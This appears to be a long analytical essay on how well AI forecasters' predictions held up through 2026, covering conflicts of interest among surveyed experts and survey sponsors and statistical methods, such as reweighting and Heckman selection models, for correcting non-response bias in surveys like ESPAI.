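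On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes the proof as about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks proofs. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Todd dates the first AI solution of a Millennium problem to September, when OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

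Some of researchers' earlier forecasts look too early when compared with later surveys. ESPAI respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that had been in the survey since 2016, and earlier dates for the other three.

### LEAP's first results

LEAP's experts came closer on the Millennium Prize Problems. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially assist in solving one by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave at most 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

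The Riemann proof meets LEAP's condition. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That is substantial assistance, even if Claude doesn't get credit for the whole solution. LEAP's condition is easier to meet than ESPAI's, which may explain part of the difference between the two surveys' forecasts.

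A forecast of 60% correctly rated a solution as more likely than not, and its Brier score is 0.16. But it gave little indication that a solution was only about a year away. If the chance had been the same every year until 2040, a 60% forecast would imply only about a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2026.

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines can make correct ones look like underestimates. In 2026, the question about Millennium problems could resolve only as "yes", because a "no" had to wait until 2040. If 100 such milestones each had a 50% chance of happening within 15 years, with the same chance every year, about four or five would happen in the first year. The forecasts for those milestones would look like underestimates, even though all 100 forecasts were correct. The ESPAI tasks that can be checked now are likewise mostly those that AI has already done. A fair test would count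 how many of the 39 tasks AI had achieved by a fixed date and compare that with how many the respondents expected by then.

Near-term forecasts avoid this problem. In late 2025, LEAP's panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025.

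The test's problems change over time, so later models could score below 33% on a new set without being less capable. The set was also small. A reader commenting on the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and that earlier models had between them already solved three. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve at least five out of 15 about one time in 20, and companies try many models. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. The accounts agree that the experts underestimated progress but differ on how badly.

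The panel's forecasts for METR's time-horizon benchmark also looked low almost immediately. In Wave 8, panelists forecast the length of the longest software tasks on which a model would succeed 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The median was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, compared with a record of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Experts had no advantage over superforecasters on this question, unlike on the AI questions of 2022.

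### Todd's scoring of 18 months

Todd's October 2026 review is the broadest comparison so far, and the one that ranks company leaders ahead of AI experts, with superforecasters and the public last. Its questions came mainly from Todd's own forecasts. In March 2025, Todd published informal figures for what AI would do by the end of 2026 if trends continued, and joined LEAP that August. The review compares the March figures with what happened, then does the same for Todd's answers to LEAP questions, and includes other people's forecasts for comparison.

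An advantage of this method is that Todd settled on the forecasts before knowing the results. But the questions weren't a random sample of questions about AI, and many were about benchmarks and revenue, which rose quickly. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A review with more questions about the wider economy would have found less underestimation.

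The forecasts of AI capability were much too low. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, Todd expected models to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panelists expected. Models had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%.

Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the 2024 speedup in progress would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the faster and slower trends, and the faster one continued. Anyone who had assumed it would continue would have done well on most of the questions.

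How accurate company leaders' forecasts look depends on whether lateness is measured as a ratio or in years. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that whatever a leader predicted within six months would take six to 18 months. A prediction that takes 18 months instead of six is off by a factor of three but only one year late, which is far less than a 28-year error on Millennium problems.

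AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the same people a much worse record. This website tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI" and marks each one as a hit or a miss. By September 2026, it had settled five, and only the one about the IMO gold medal was a hit. Three of the four misses were predictions about 2025 by heads of AI companies: Elon Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human, Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce. A prediction that comes true one month late is scored the same as one that never comes true. Loud public predictions are also likely to be bolder than the same executives' answers on a questionnaire would be.

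In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own scenario, *AI 2027*, which describes in detail a future where AI advances extremely fast. They found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later revised to 75%. The scenario overestimated the pace of progress but underestimated how much the largest AI company would earn. It projected $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual rate at around $65 billion.

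### Forecasters with short timelines

In a 2025 survey by AI Digest, which publishes explanations of AI developments, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year. The organisers recruited them mostly through social media and a newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from it above 10%. They expected HLMI far sooner than ESPAI's respondents did, and were more worried about it.

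| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

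The benchmark forecasts were about right overall. Two were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. OpenAI's o3 raised several of the starting scores early in the survey, including FrontierMath's to 24%, so later respondents had to predict smaller jumps than the table suggests. Forecasting one year ahead from a recent score is also much easier than forecasting three years ahead, as the XPT's participants had to do.

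Even so, this group compares well with LEAP on FrontierMath. The AI Digest respondents expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, who answered months later and had higher expectations than most of the panel, predicted only 32% by the end of 2026.

The respondents' largest error was underestimating revenue, even though they were a bullish group. This was partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the shortfall. The respondents also overestimated the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem, expecting 2% when the result was about 0.6%.

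Epoch AI then split the respondents by their HLMI timelines, the most direct test available of whether people with short timelines forecast better. Those who expected HLMI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but were no more accurate. Their average score was −0.014, compared with +0.059 for people with later timelines (higher is better). A difference that size would arise by chance about 39% of the time.

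This result suggests that people with short timelines were not better forecasters overall in 2025, at least among those who follow AI closely enough to answer such a survey. It can't show how they compare with typical academics, since even most of the "later" group expected HLMI by 2040.

### From short-range accuracy to long-range beliefs

A good forecasting record during fast progress is weak evidence that a group is better informed. Suppose a reader thinks lab researchers are equally likely to be better informed or merely bullish. In a period of fast progress, they have a 90% chance of beating academics if they are better informed and an 80% chance if they are merely bullish. Seeing them win should raise the reader's confidence that they are better informed only from 50% to 53%. In a slow period, the chances might be 60% and 10%, and a win would raise their confidence from 50% to 86%,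 but there has been no such period in recent years.

Benchmark forecasts may also be only weakly related to timelines. Someone can expect scores to rise rapidly and still think HLMI is decades away, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the skills that matter. Epoch AI identifies this doubt as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much longer timelines. They could still disagree about HLMI even if both forecast next year's scores perfectly.

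The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. With at most 169 participants, the comparison would usually have detected a correlation of about 0.2 or more, so any true relationship is probably weak. The estimates of the most accurate quarter of participants therefore don't clearly show whether the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI or the experts' 3% is nearer the truth. Extinction depends on how people and institutions respond to capable AI, and predicting a mathematics score doesn't test a forecaster's judgement of that response.

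None of these comparisons separates frontier-lab staff from academics. LEAP could, because its panel includes both and its questions keep resolving. The institute already plans to identify its most accurate forecasters and look at what else they believe. To learn whether lab staff know more, it would need to compare their accuracy with that of academics both on questions where AI progress was slower than expected and on questions where it was faster.

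## Conflicts of interest among experts and survey sponsors

Readers who can't check a forecast often judge it partly by what the forecaster stands to gain. A lab employee with shares may profit if investors expect AI to advance quickly, and a professor may rely on a company's grants. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) defines a *conflict of interest* broadly, as any loyalty, concern or other influence that tends to make someone's judgement less reliable when others depend on it. A person can have such a conflict and still give an honest and accurate answer.

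### How an interest could change an answer

Some respondents might deliberately overstate their views. A lab employee who privately expects HLMI in 2045 could write 2035 to support the company's story. In a large anonymous survey, this achieves almost nothing. If ESPAI's headline date were a simple average of its 1,714 HLMI answers, moving one answer ten years earlier would shift the average by about two days.

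Motivated reasoning is harder to rule out because it needs no audience. An engineer with company shares may sincerely report the belief it produces.

People can hide a belief because they fear it will hurt them professionally. A lab employee might worry that a manager will learn of their high risk estimate, and a professor might worry that giving an early date for HLMI will look foolish to colleagues.

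The pressure on an expert depends on the kind of tie they have to a company. A research grant doesn't rise in value with the company's share price, so a professor with a grant gains less from short timelines than an employee with equity. The professor may care more about getting the next grant, which is a reason to avoid offending the company. Consulting work creates a similar pressure. A professor who also holds a part-time company post with shares has much the same interests as a full-time employee.

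Researchers can also have a stake in AI progress being slow. Someone who has spent 20 years on an alternative to today's language models will gain standing if those models stall, and may be quick to notice their failures. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, a paper on how doctors write treatment guidelines, cites a warning that researchers who have staked their careers on a theory tend to resist evidence against their whole field. *Conclusions in systematic reviews of mammography for breast cancer screening* found that 63% of conclusions by clinicians favoured screening, compared with 32% of those by public health researchers and other non-clinicians. The clinicians may have known more about screening, but many of them also worked in specialties that provide it.

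| Respondent | Likely pull on timelines | Likely pull on risk estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee with shares | Earlier | Lower if alarm leads to costly regulation, higher if it makes the lab's safety work seem essential |
| Academic with company grants or consulting work | Slightly earlier | Probably lower, to avoid offending the company |
| Academic committed to a rival approach | Later, unless the rival approach is the one expected to succeed | Lower if danger seems to require current methods to work |
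| Researcher whose grants are for reducing AI risk | Earlier | Higher |

A lab employee's interests can also conflict with one another. Short timelines make the company look valuable, but someone who expects very capable AI soon has more reason to think it will be dangerous, and high risk estimates might bring regulation that lowers the company's share price. A critic can find a self-interested motive for either a high or a low risk estimate from a lab, so finding one is poor evidence that the estimate is wrong.

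### How many AI academics have company ties

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, looked up 267 computer science professors at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They checked websites and CVs for grants or awards from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Of the 135 professors who worked on AI, 48 had received such funding, 35 apparently had not, and 52 had published too little information to tell.

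Of the AI professors whose funding was known, 58% had company funding. The share among all 135 could be from 36%, if none of the others had company funding, to 74%, if all of them did. A wider definition that also counted past jobs, internships and doctoral funding included 125 of the 148 computer science professors with known histories.

These figures cover the whole careers of professors at four elite universities, so they probably exceed the share of ordinary academics with a current tie. A small award in 2008 counts the same as a large grant in 2020. Abdalla and Abdalla did not ask what the professors believed about AI, and they say they cannot show that the companies intended to influence anyone.

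Counting papers instead of people can make company ties look more common. Bosten and Kleinberg found a company-affiliated author on 28% of 58,687 papers about language processing published since 2000, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They count every such paper as having a conflict of interest, even if only one of ten authors works for a company. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) found that 49% of 295 papers in leading journals had recent company ties, but only 21% of the 1,210 authors did. An opinion survey counts people, so the share of authors with ties is the better guide to how many of its respondents would have them.

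Some academics with large stakes in AI companies identify themselves only as academics when they publish. According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), five of the 17 authors of a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose positions at for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. A professor who has founded a company could choose "academia" in a survey that asks only whether respondents work in academia or industry.

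### What medicine shows about financial ties

Researchers have measured the link between money and opinions far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. The Cochrane review *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports* combined 21 studies. Documents whose authors had financial ties were 1.26 times as likely to recommend a drug or device (95% interval 1.09 to 1.44). For opinion pieces the ratio was 2.62, but the interval was 0.91 to 7.55, so the difference could be due to chance.

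Fifteen of the 21 studies compared documents that may have differed in other ways, such as which drugs they covered. A company may also hire doctors who already like its drug. This is a medical example of career sorting, and it would produce a link between money and opinion even if the money changed nobody's mind.

Votes on expert committees resemble survey answers because each member judges the same evidence and answers the same question. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses such committees for advice on drugs. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members. The odds of voting in favour of a drug's maker were 1.49 times as high for members with a financial interest only in that company as for members without ties. If members without ties split evenly, that would mean a 60% chance of a favourable vote. For members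 who sat on an advisory board only for that company, the odds ratio was 4.97, which would mean an 83% chance under the same assumption.

Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors voted much like members without ties. Funding from competitors can also bias conclusions against a product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a study of reviews about artificial sweeteners, found favourable conclusions in 18 of 22 reviews by authors with food industry ties, compared with four of nine by authors without them. Competing industries had funded all four of the unfavourable reviews by authors with ties.

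Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, in *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, reviewed 18 studies and found mixed results on whether financial ties were linked to how committee members voted. The results were much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. Their odds of giving favourable testimony were 3.0 to 6.1 times as high if they had financial ties.

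### How far the medical evidence applies to forecasts

Many of the ways money can bias a medical paper have no equivalent in a survey. *Conflict of interest disclosure in biomedical research* lists several, including testing a drug against a weak alternative, reporting only some outcomes, and never publishing a completed trial. Someone who answers ESPAI can't choose the question or withhold an unwelcome result after seeing it.

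Bias in judging evidence is more likely to carry over to AI experts. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* found that conclusions matched results less often in company-sponsored studies than in other studies. If money can influence how researchers interpret their own results, it could also influence how AI experts interpret a chart of AI progress.

But FDA committee members vote on the record and can affect whether a drug reaches the market, whereas anonymous forecasters can't impress the public with their answers and have almost no effect on the outcome. Deliberate overstatement should therefore be rarer in surveys, though motivated reasoning could be just as common. The difference between speakers and voting members is also a reason not to assume lab employees' survey answers are as one-sided as their chief executives' speeches.

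In medicine, the biases from ties to several drug companies can cancel out, because approval of one company's drug may hurt its rivals. That result probably doesn't apply to AI timelines, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all look more valuable if HLMI seems close. A professor with grants from all three may therefore have more reason to expect HLMI soon than a professor with a grant from only one.

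Suppose that 40% of researchers without ties expect HLMI by 2040, and that ties multiply this share by 1.26, as in the combined medical result. About 50% of researchers with ties would then expect it by 2040. If 30% of respondents had ties, the survey result would be 43% instead of 40%. Nobody has measured the true effect on forecasts, which could be smaller or larger.

### The dispute over ESPAI's sponsors

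A sponsor can influence a survey even if every respondent answers honestly, because the people it pays choose the questions and write up the results. Cochrane's review of sponsorship found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 1.34 times as likely as other studies to reach favourable conclusions. They did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on one. A careful method is therefore reassuring but doesn't rule out a sponsor's influence.

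Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records a $345,000 grant for the 2023 ESPAI. Open Philanthropy recommended the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy also lists $620,000 of general support for AI Impacts in 2023, and earlier grants going back to at least 2018. Both funders' case for spending money on AI risk looks stronger if many researchers are worried, although neither was selling a product through the survey.

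Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* described Open Philanthropy and other funders of AI Impacts as promoters of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. The article reported that some researchers suspected the movement had influenced how the survey asked about extinction.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that some told respondents to assume HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. This assumption can make a risk look larger. Someone who gives HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, puts the overall risk from HLMI at 6%, but the survey would record 10%. The criticism doesn't apply to ESPAI's separate extinction questions, which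 don't make that assumption and still produced medians of 5% or 10%.

Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part in the survey because it asked about extinction without explaining how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the six venues did not include the main conferences on AI ethics. A sponsor's interests could influence both the wording of questions and the choice of venues, but organisers could make the same choices for other reasons.

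Katja Grace, who leads the survey, told Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider extinction a real concern. She had also written a detailed argument against expecting AI to cause extinction, and said that beliefs within AI Impacts vary more than outsiders think.

AI Impacts replied in its later FAQ to the charge that the survey is biased to please funders. It said money for this kind of work had been easy to find, so the organisers had little reason to please anyone. It also said that much of the funding went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing non-response bias and then introduce bias to please a funder.

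This is a good answer to the accusation that the organisers deliberately distorted the results, but it is less convincing about selection by funders. A foundation that worries about AI risk will tend to support researchers who already think extinction is worth asking about, and who can then design the survey as they think best. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same process in industry funding, where companies can change a field's conclusions simply by supporting scientists whose topics and methods suit them. The ease of finding money could even be a sign of such selection.

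The payments to respondents don't settle whether there was a conflict of interest either. If all 2,778 respondents had taken the $50, the total would have been about $139,000, or 40% of the grant. Paying respondents also doesn't affect which questions they see.

Some of ESPAI's methods limit how much a sponsor could influence the results. Grace and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published anonymised answers, so critics can recalculate the results. AI Impacts adds that half the respondents answered questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

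Open Philanthropy also supported the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, so that survey can't serve as a check from an unrelated sponsor. The other funders they list include the Long-Term Future Fund and the Minerva Research Initiative. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reports other answers from their survey, discloses the Open Philanthropy grant in its funding statement but not in its competing interests statement, which declares none.

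### What AI surveys record about interests

ESPAI, LEAP and the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues all group respondents by workplace or profession, but reveal little about what respondents own or who funds them. Organisers may collect more than they publish, but no major survey appears to have published forecasts broken down by respondents' shareholdings, grants or consulting income.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), a survey of experts on how AI labs should behave, disclosed more than most surveys by listing the names and employers of respondents who agreed to be named. Those listed included people at Google DeepMind and Open Philanthropy, but 18 respondents did not give permission. An employer's name also doesn't show whether someone holds shares in AI companies.

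### Asking about financial ties

A survey could ask whether respondents own shares or options in an AI company, roughly how much of their wealth these make up, and whether they have received grants or consulting fees from such a company in the past few years. It could also ask whether their research would gain or lose importance if current methods reached HLMI. The FDA already collects financial information from its advisers on a form and bars them from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026).

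These questions would reveal ties that a job title does not show, such as a professor's shares. They would also lengthen the survey and might put off lab staff, who are already the hardest to recruit. Organisers would need precise wording, since *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that researchers differ on whether past funding, access to data and collaboration count as competing interests. The period that disclosures must cover also varies between journals, from three years at *Nature* to five at *Science*.

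Voluntary disclosure also misses many conflicts. Of the 227 social media papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had company ties that Bak-Coleman and colleagues considered disclosable. Public records are incomplete too, and showed company funding in only 14% of the years in which journal editors' CVs listed it. Medicine sometimes has better records. In *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013) checked 254 guideline authors against an official Danish list and found conflicts for 135. AI researchers have no comparable list, but people may disclose more in an anonymous survey than in a published paper.

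With this data, organisers can report forecasts separately for people with and without ties, so that readers can see whether shareholders expect HLMI sooner than colleagues without shares. A difference would not prove that owning shares changed anyone's forecast, because employees who expect fast progress may choose to keep more of their shares. Reporting results for small groups could also identify respondents. Zhang's team withheld its individual data because the field is small enough for readers to recognise people, and a group such as "senior OpenAI researchers with large shareholdings" would be much smaller.

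### Excluding people with conflicts

Excluding every expert with a financial interest removes the effect of that interest, but it also removes those experts' knowledge and honest opinions. Suppose that 30% of a field works at frontier labs, and that without any financial interest, lab researchers would on average expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2040 and everyone else in 2050. Suppose also that owning shares in their labs leads the lab researchers to report 2036 instead.

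| | Lab researchers | Everyone else | Average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs without the interest | 2040 | 2050 | 2047 | None |
| Survey that includes the labs | 2036 | 2050 | 2045.8 | 1.2 years too early |
| Survey that excludes the labs | Left out | 2050 | 2050 | 3 years too late |

If a survey excludes people who work at the labs, the error is *w* times the gap between their honest beliefs and those of other experts, where *w* is the labs' share of the field. If it includes them, the error is *w* times the amount their conflict of interest shifts their answers. With a gap of ten years and a shift of four, excluding the labs more than doubles the error.

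When the honest gap and the conflict of interest shift the forecast date in the same direction, excluding experts who have the conflict helps only if the conflict causes more than half of the observed gap. Here it causes four of the 14 years. If it caused ten years and the honest gap were four, exclusion would reduce the error from 3 years to 1.2 years.

Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or sharply reducing financial relationships between companies and academics, because they think disclosure reveals the problem without fixing it. A strict rule would leave few people to survey, since only 23 of the 148 professors with known histories had no tie under the wider definition. Medicine has had a similar debate. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes a study by James Cooper and Joseph Golec, which suggested that fears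 of pro-industry bias may be misplaced and that strict rules keep highly qualified people off the committees.

A safer way to use exclusion is to publish the result both with and without conflicted respondents. If the two forecast dates are close, their conflicts can't have had much effect unless a real difference in belief happened to offset it.

### Anonymity and payment for accuracy

Anonymity mainly helps people who fear professional consequences. A lab employee can report a 30% risk of catastrophe without worrying that a journalist will quote it, and a professor can give an early date without colleagues finding out. Anonymity also removes the incentive to impress the public, but it doesn't reduce motivated reasoning, and it prevents outsiders from checking disclosures or seeing who forecasts well. In the questionnaire for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), AI Impacts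 promised to keep responses anonymous in a published dataset, but some employees may still not trust such a promise when the invitation arrives at a work address.

Paying for accuracy gives respondents a reason to say what they think and to examine it more carefully. ESPAI instead paid $50 for any completed survey, so respondents earned the same amount whether their answers were careful, careless or slanted. Even a small reward for accuracy could outweigh the benefit of deliberate exaggeration, since one anonymous answer has no noticeable effect on a company's value. Such a reward would do less to correct sincere but mistaken beliefs.

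The main difficulty with paying respondents for accurate long-range forecasts is the long wait for payment. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 20 years is worth about $38 today, and nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting human extinction. Organisers can pay for accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, but accuracy on short-range forecasts is weak evidence of accuracy on long-range ones. Organisers would also have to keep respondents' identities to pay them, though an independent body could hold the names separately from the answers so that neither the sponsor nor an employer could connect them.

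### Designing a survey with critics

Critics and organisers could also write the questions together. If AI Impacts and critics such as Dietterich designed a version of ESPAI, they might first ask whether HLMI will ever exist, then ask about its effects, and give extinction and present-day harms equal space. They would agree on the analysis before seeing any answers. This addresses a sponsor's influence over the questions, which disclosure by respondents cannot do.

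Joint design takes longer, and a compromise might produce vague questions that neither side likes. Changing the wording would also make the results harder to compare with earlier years. One solution is to let each side write its own version and randomly assign respondents to one of the two. With 2,778 respondents split evenly, the survey would have about an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in the share who give extinction at least a 5% chance. If the two versions produced similar answers, it would be hard to argue that the sponsor's wording had caused the result. Mitchell's objection concerns who is invited, so to test it the organisers would also have to invite authors from the ethics conferences.

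## Statistical corrections and an estimate of the skew

Statisticians have several ways to adjust a past survey's results for the people it missed, or at least to show how much difference those people could make. All of these methods require assumptions about people who gave no answer.

### Reweighting

Reweighting counts under-represented groups more heavily. For example, Grace and colleagues found that industry researchers were 61% as common among ESPAI 2023 respondents as among non-respondents. Suppose 25% of respondents worked in industry.

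1. Industry's share of the non-respondents is 25% ÷ 0.61, or 41%.
2. Respondents were 15% of the people contacted and non-respondents 85%. Industry's share of everyone contacted is therefore 0.15 × 25% + 0.85 × 41%, or about 39%.
3. Each industry answer gets a weight of 39 ÷ 25, or about 1.5. Every other answer gets 61 ÷ 75, or about 0.8.
4. The analyst averages the weighted answers. For the headline year, this means weighting each person's probability curve before averaging the curves.

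The correction raises industry's share by 14 percentage points, so it moves the overall average by 14% of the gap between industry researchers' average and everyone else's. A two-year gap would move the overall average by about three months, and a 15-year gap would move it by about two years.

The 25% is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it very strongly. As a fraction of the gap, the correction is about 0.54 times industry's share of the respondents. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 20% of respondents had no academic post. Using that figure as industry's share would give a correction of 11% of the gap, and a 40% share would give 22%.

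Weighting also makes a survey slightly less precise, because some answers count more than others. With these weights, ESPAI's 2,778 answers would be about as precise as 2,530 unweighted ones.

When AI Impacts announced the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter asked for a weighted version but expected the weighting to change little. That seems right for the differences between groups that ESPAI can measure.

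### How reweighting changed a survey of economists

Reweighting had larger effects in Karger and colleagues' study of AI's economic impact. Of the economists who took part, 26% had more than 20 years of experience, compared with 57% of those on the invitation lists. North Americans made up 35% of participants but 55% of the lists.

The team corrected both imbalances by raking, which adjusts the weights until the shares for experience match their targets, then does the same for region. The second adjustment usually disturbs the first, so the computer repeats both until all the shares match. After raking, the economist with the largest weight counted 13 times as much as the one with the smallest, and accounted for about 6% of the total weight.

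| Median forecast by economists for the United States | Unweighted | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, late 2040s | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Share of adults working or seeking work, 2050 | 60.0% | 58.3% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | 58.0% | 55.0% |

Reweighting moderated the economists' growth forecasts for rapid AI progress but made their forecasts for work more dramatic. Knowing only that older North Americans were missing would not have been enough to predict both changes.

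Before reweighting, rapid progress lowered the median forecast for the share of adults in the workforce by two percentage points. Reweighting lowered the rapid-progress forecast by another three. Karger and colleagues point out that the changes from reweighting are small next to the ranges of outcomes the economists considered plausible. But those ranges measure the economists' uncertainty about the future, and a survey can misstate the typical economist's view even if every economist is very unsure.

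The sample was too small to adjust for everything, and the team did not weight by citations. Economists with at least 10,000 citations made up 26% of the lists but 10% of participants. If the most cited economists think differently from others with similar experience, the reweighted results still miss part of that difference.

### What reweighting can't correct

Frontier-lab researchers who publish nothing are not on ESPAI's invitation list, so the survey has no answers from them to weight. Suppose they make up 5% of the field and expect HLMI in 2035 on average, while the industry and academic researchers on the list both have an average of 2050. The average for the whole field would then be 2049.25. Reweighting the industry and academic respondents would leave the survey's average at 2050, because both groups have the same average.

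An analyst could instead weight industry up to its share of the whole field. With the 68% share that Akcigit and colleagues found in payroll records, the correction would be 43% of the gap instead of 14%. This assumes that company researchers who publish nothing have the same views as those who publish and answer surveys. That assumption is least likely to hold for the labs, where secrecy and strong beliefs may go together.

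Reweighting also assumes that people who answer have similar views to people in the same group who don't. If that is false, reweighting can make the result worse. Suppose industry researchers expect HLMI in 2045 on average, but those with the earliest dates are too busy to reply, so the industry respondents average 2055. Academics average 2050 whether they reply or not. Giving the industry respondents more weight would then move the estimate later, even though the true average across both groups is earlier than 2050.

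| | Industry's share | Industry's average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone contacted | 39% | 2045 | 2048.1 |
| Respondents, unweighted | 25% | 2055 | 2051.3 |
| Respondents, reweighted | 39% | 2055 | 2051.9 |

The correction increases the error from 3.2 years to 3.9, because it gives more weight to a group whose answers are misleading.

### The Heckman selection model

The economist James Heckman developed a model for cases like this, in which the decision to answer may be related to the answer itself. It has two equations:

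inclination to reply = effect of known traits + effect of the invitation + *u*

belief = effect of known traits + *e*

A person replies if the first sum is above zero. The terms *u* and *e* cover everything the survey team can't see, such as how busy someone is. If *u* and *e* are unrelated, respondents with given traits have the same average belief as non-respondents with those traits. If they have a correlation ρ, and both follow normal distributions, the earlier Roy-model formula gives the error, with replying in place of staying at a university:

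error in respondents' average = ρ × σ × φ(z) ÷ response rate.

At a 15% response rate, φ(z) ÷ 0.15 is 1.55. If beliefs have a standard deviation (σ) of ten years and ρ is 0.3, the respondents' average date is 4.7 years too late.

To estimate ρ, an analyst first uses data on everyone contacted to estimate each person's chance of replying, then checks whether respondents who were unlikely to reply hold different beliefs from those who were likely to. Someone who replies despite a low chance of doing so probably has a high *u*. If such people also tend to give later dates, *u* and *e* are related, and the analyst can estimate how far the average is off.

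A Heckman correction needs a variable that affects people's chance of replying but has no other connection to their beliefs. Workplace is unsuitable because lab researchers may reply less often and expect high-level machine intelligence sooner. Without a suitable variable, the estimate depends entirely on the assumption that the error terms *u* and *e* follow normal distributions, which nobody can check for people who didn't answer.

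### Could ESPAI's payment experiment help?

Randomly assigned payments, like those in ESPAI's pilot, are close to ideal for this purpose. Because the $50 offer was random, the paid and unpaid groups should have held the same beliefs on average. Money might make some people answer more carelessly, but it is unlikely to change when they expect HLMI.

But the pilot was far too small to detect the skew reliably. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 1,003 addresses in each group, of which about 920 would have worked. Suppose 15% of the paid group and 8% of the unpaid group replied, and 62% of those gave a usable HLMI forecast, as in the full survey. That would give 85 paid forecasts and 46 unpaid ones. If ρ is 0.3, the unpaid group's average would be only 0.9 years later than the paid group's, even though the paid group's average would itself be 4.7 years too late.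 Samples of this size can reliably detect only differences of about five years or more. Detecting a difference of 0.9 years would take roughly 58,000 working addresses, three times as many as ESPAI had.

The unpaid condition lasted only from October 11 to October 15, so any later answers from that group don't count as unpaid.

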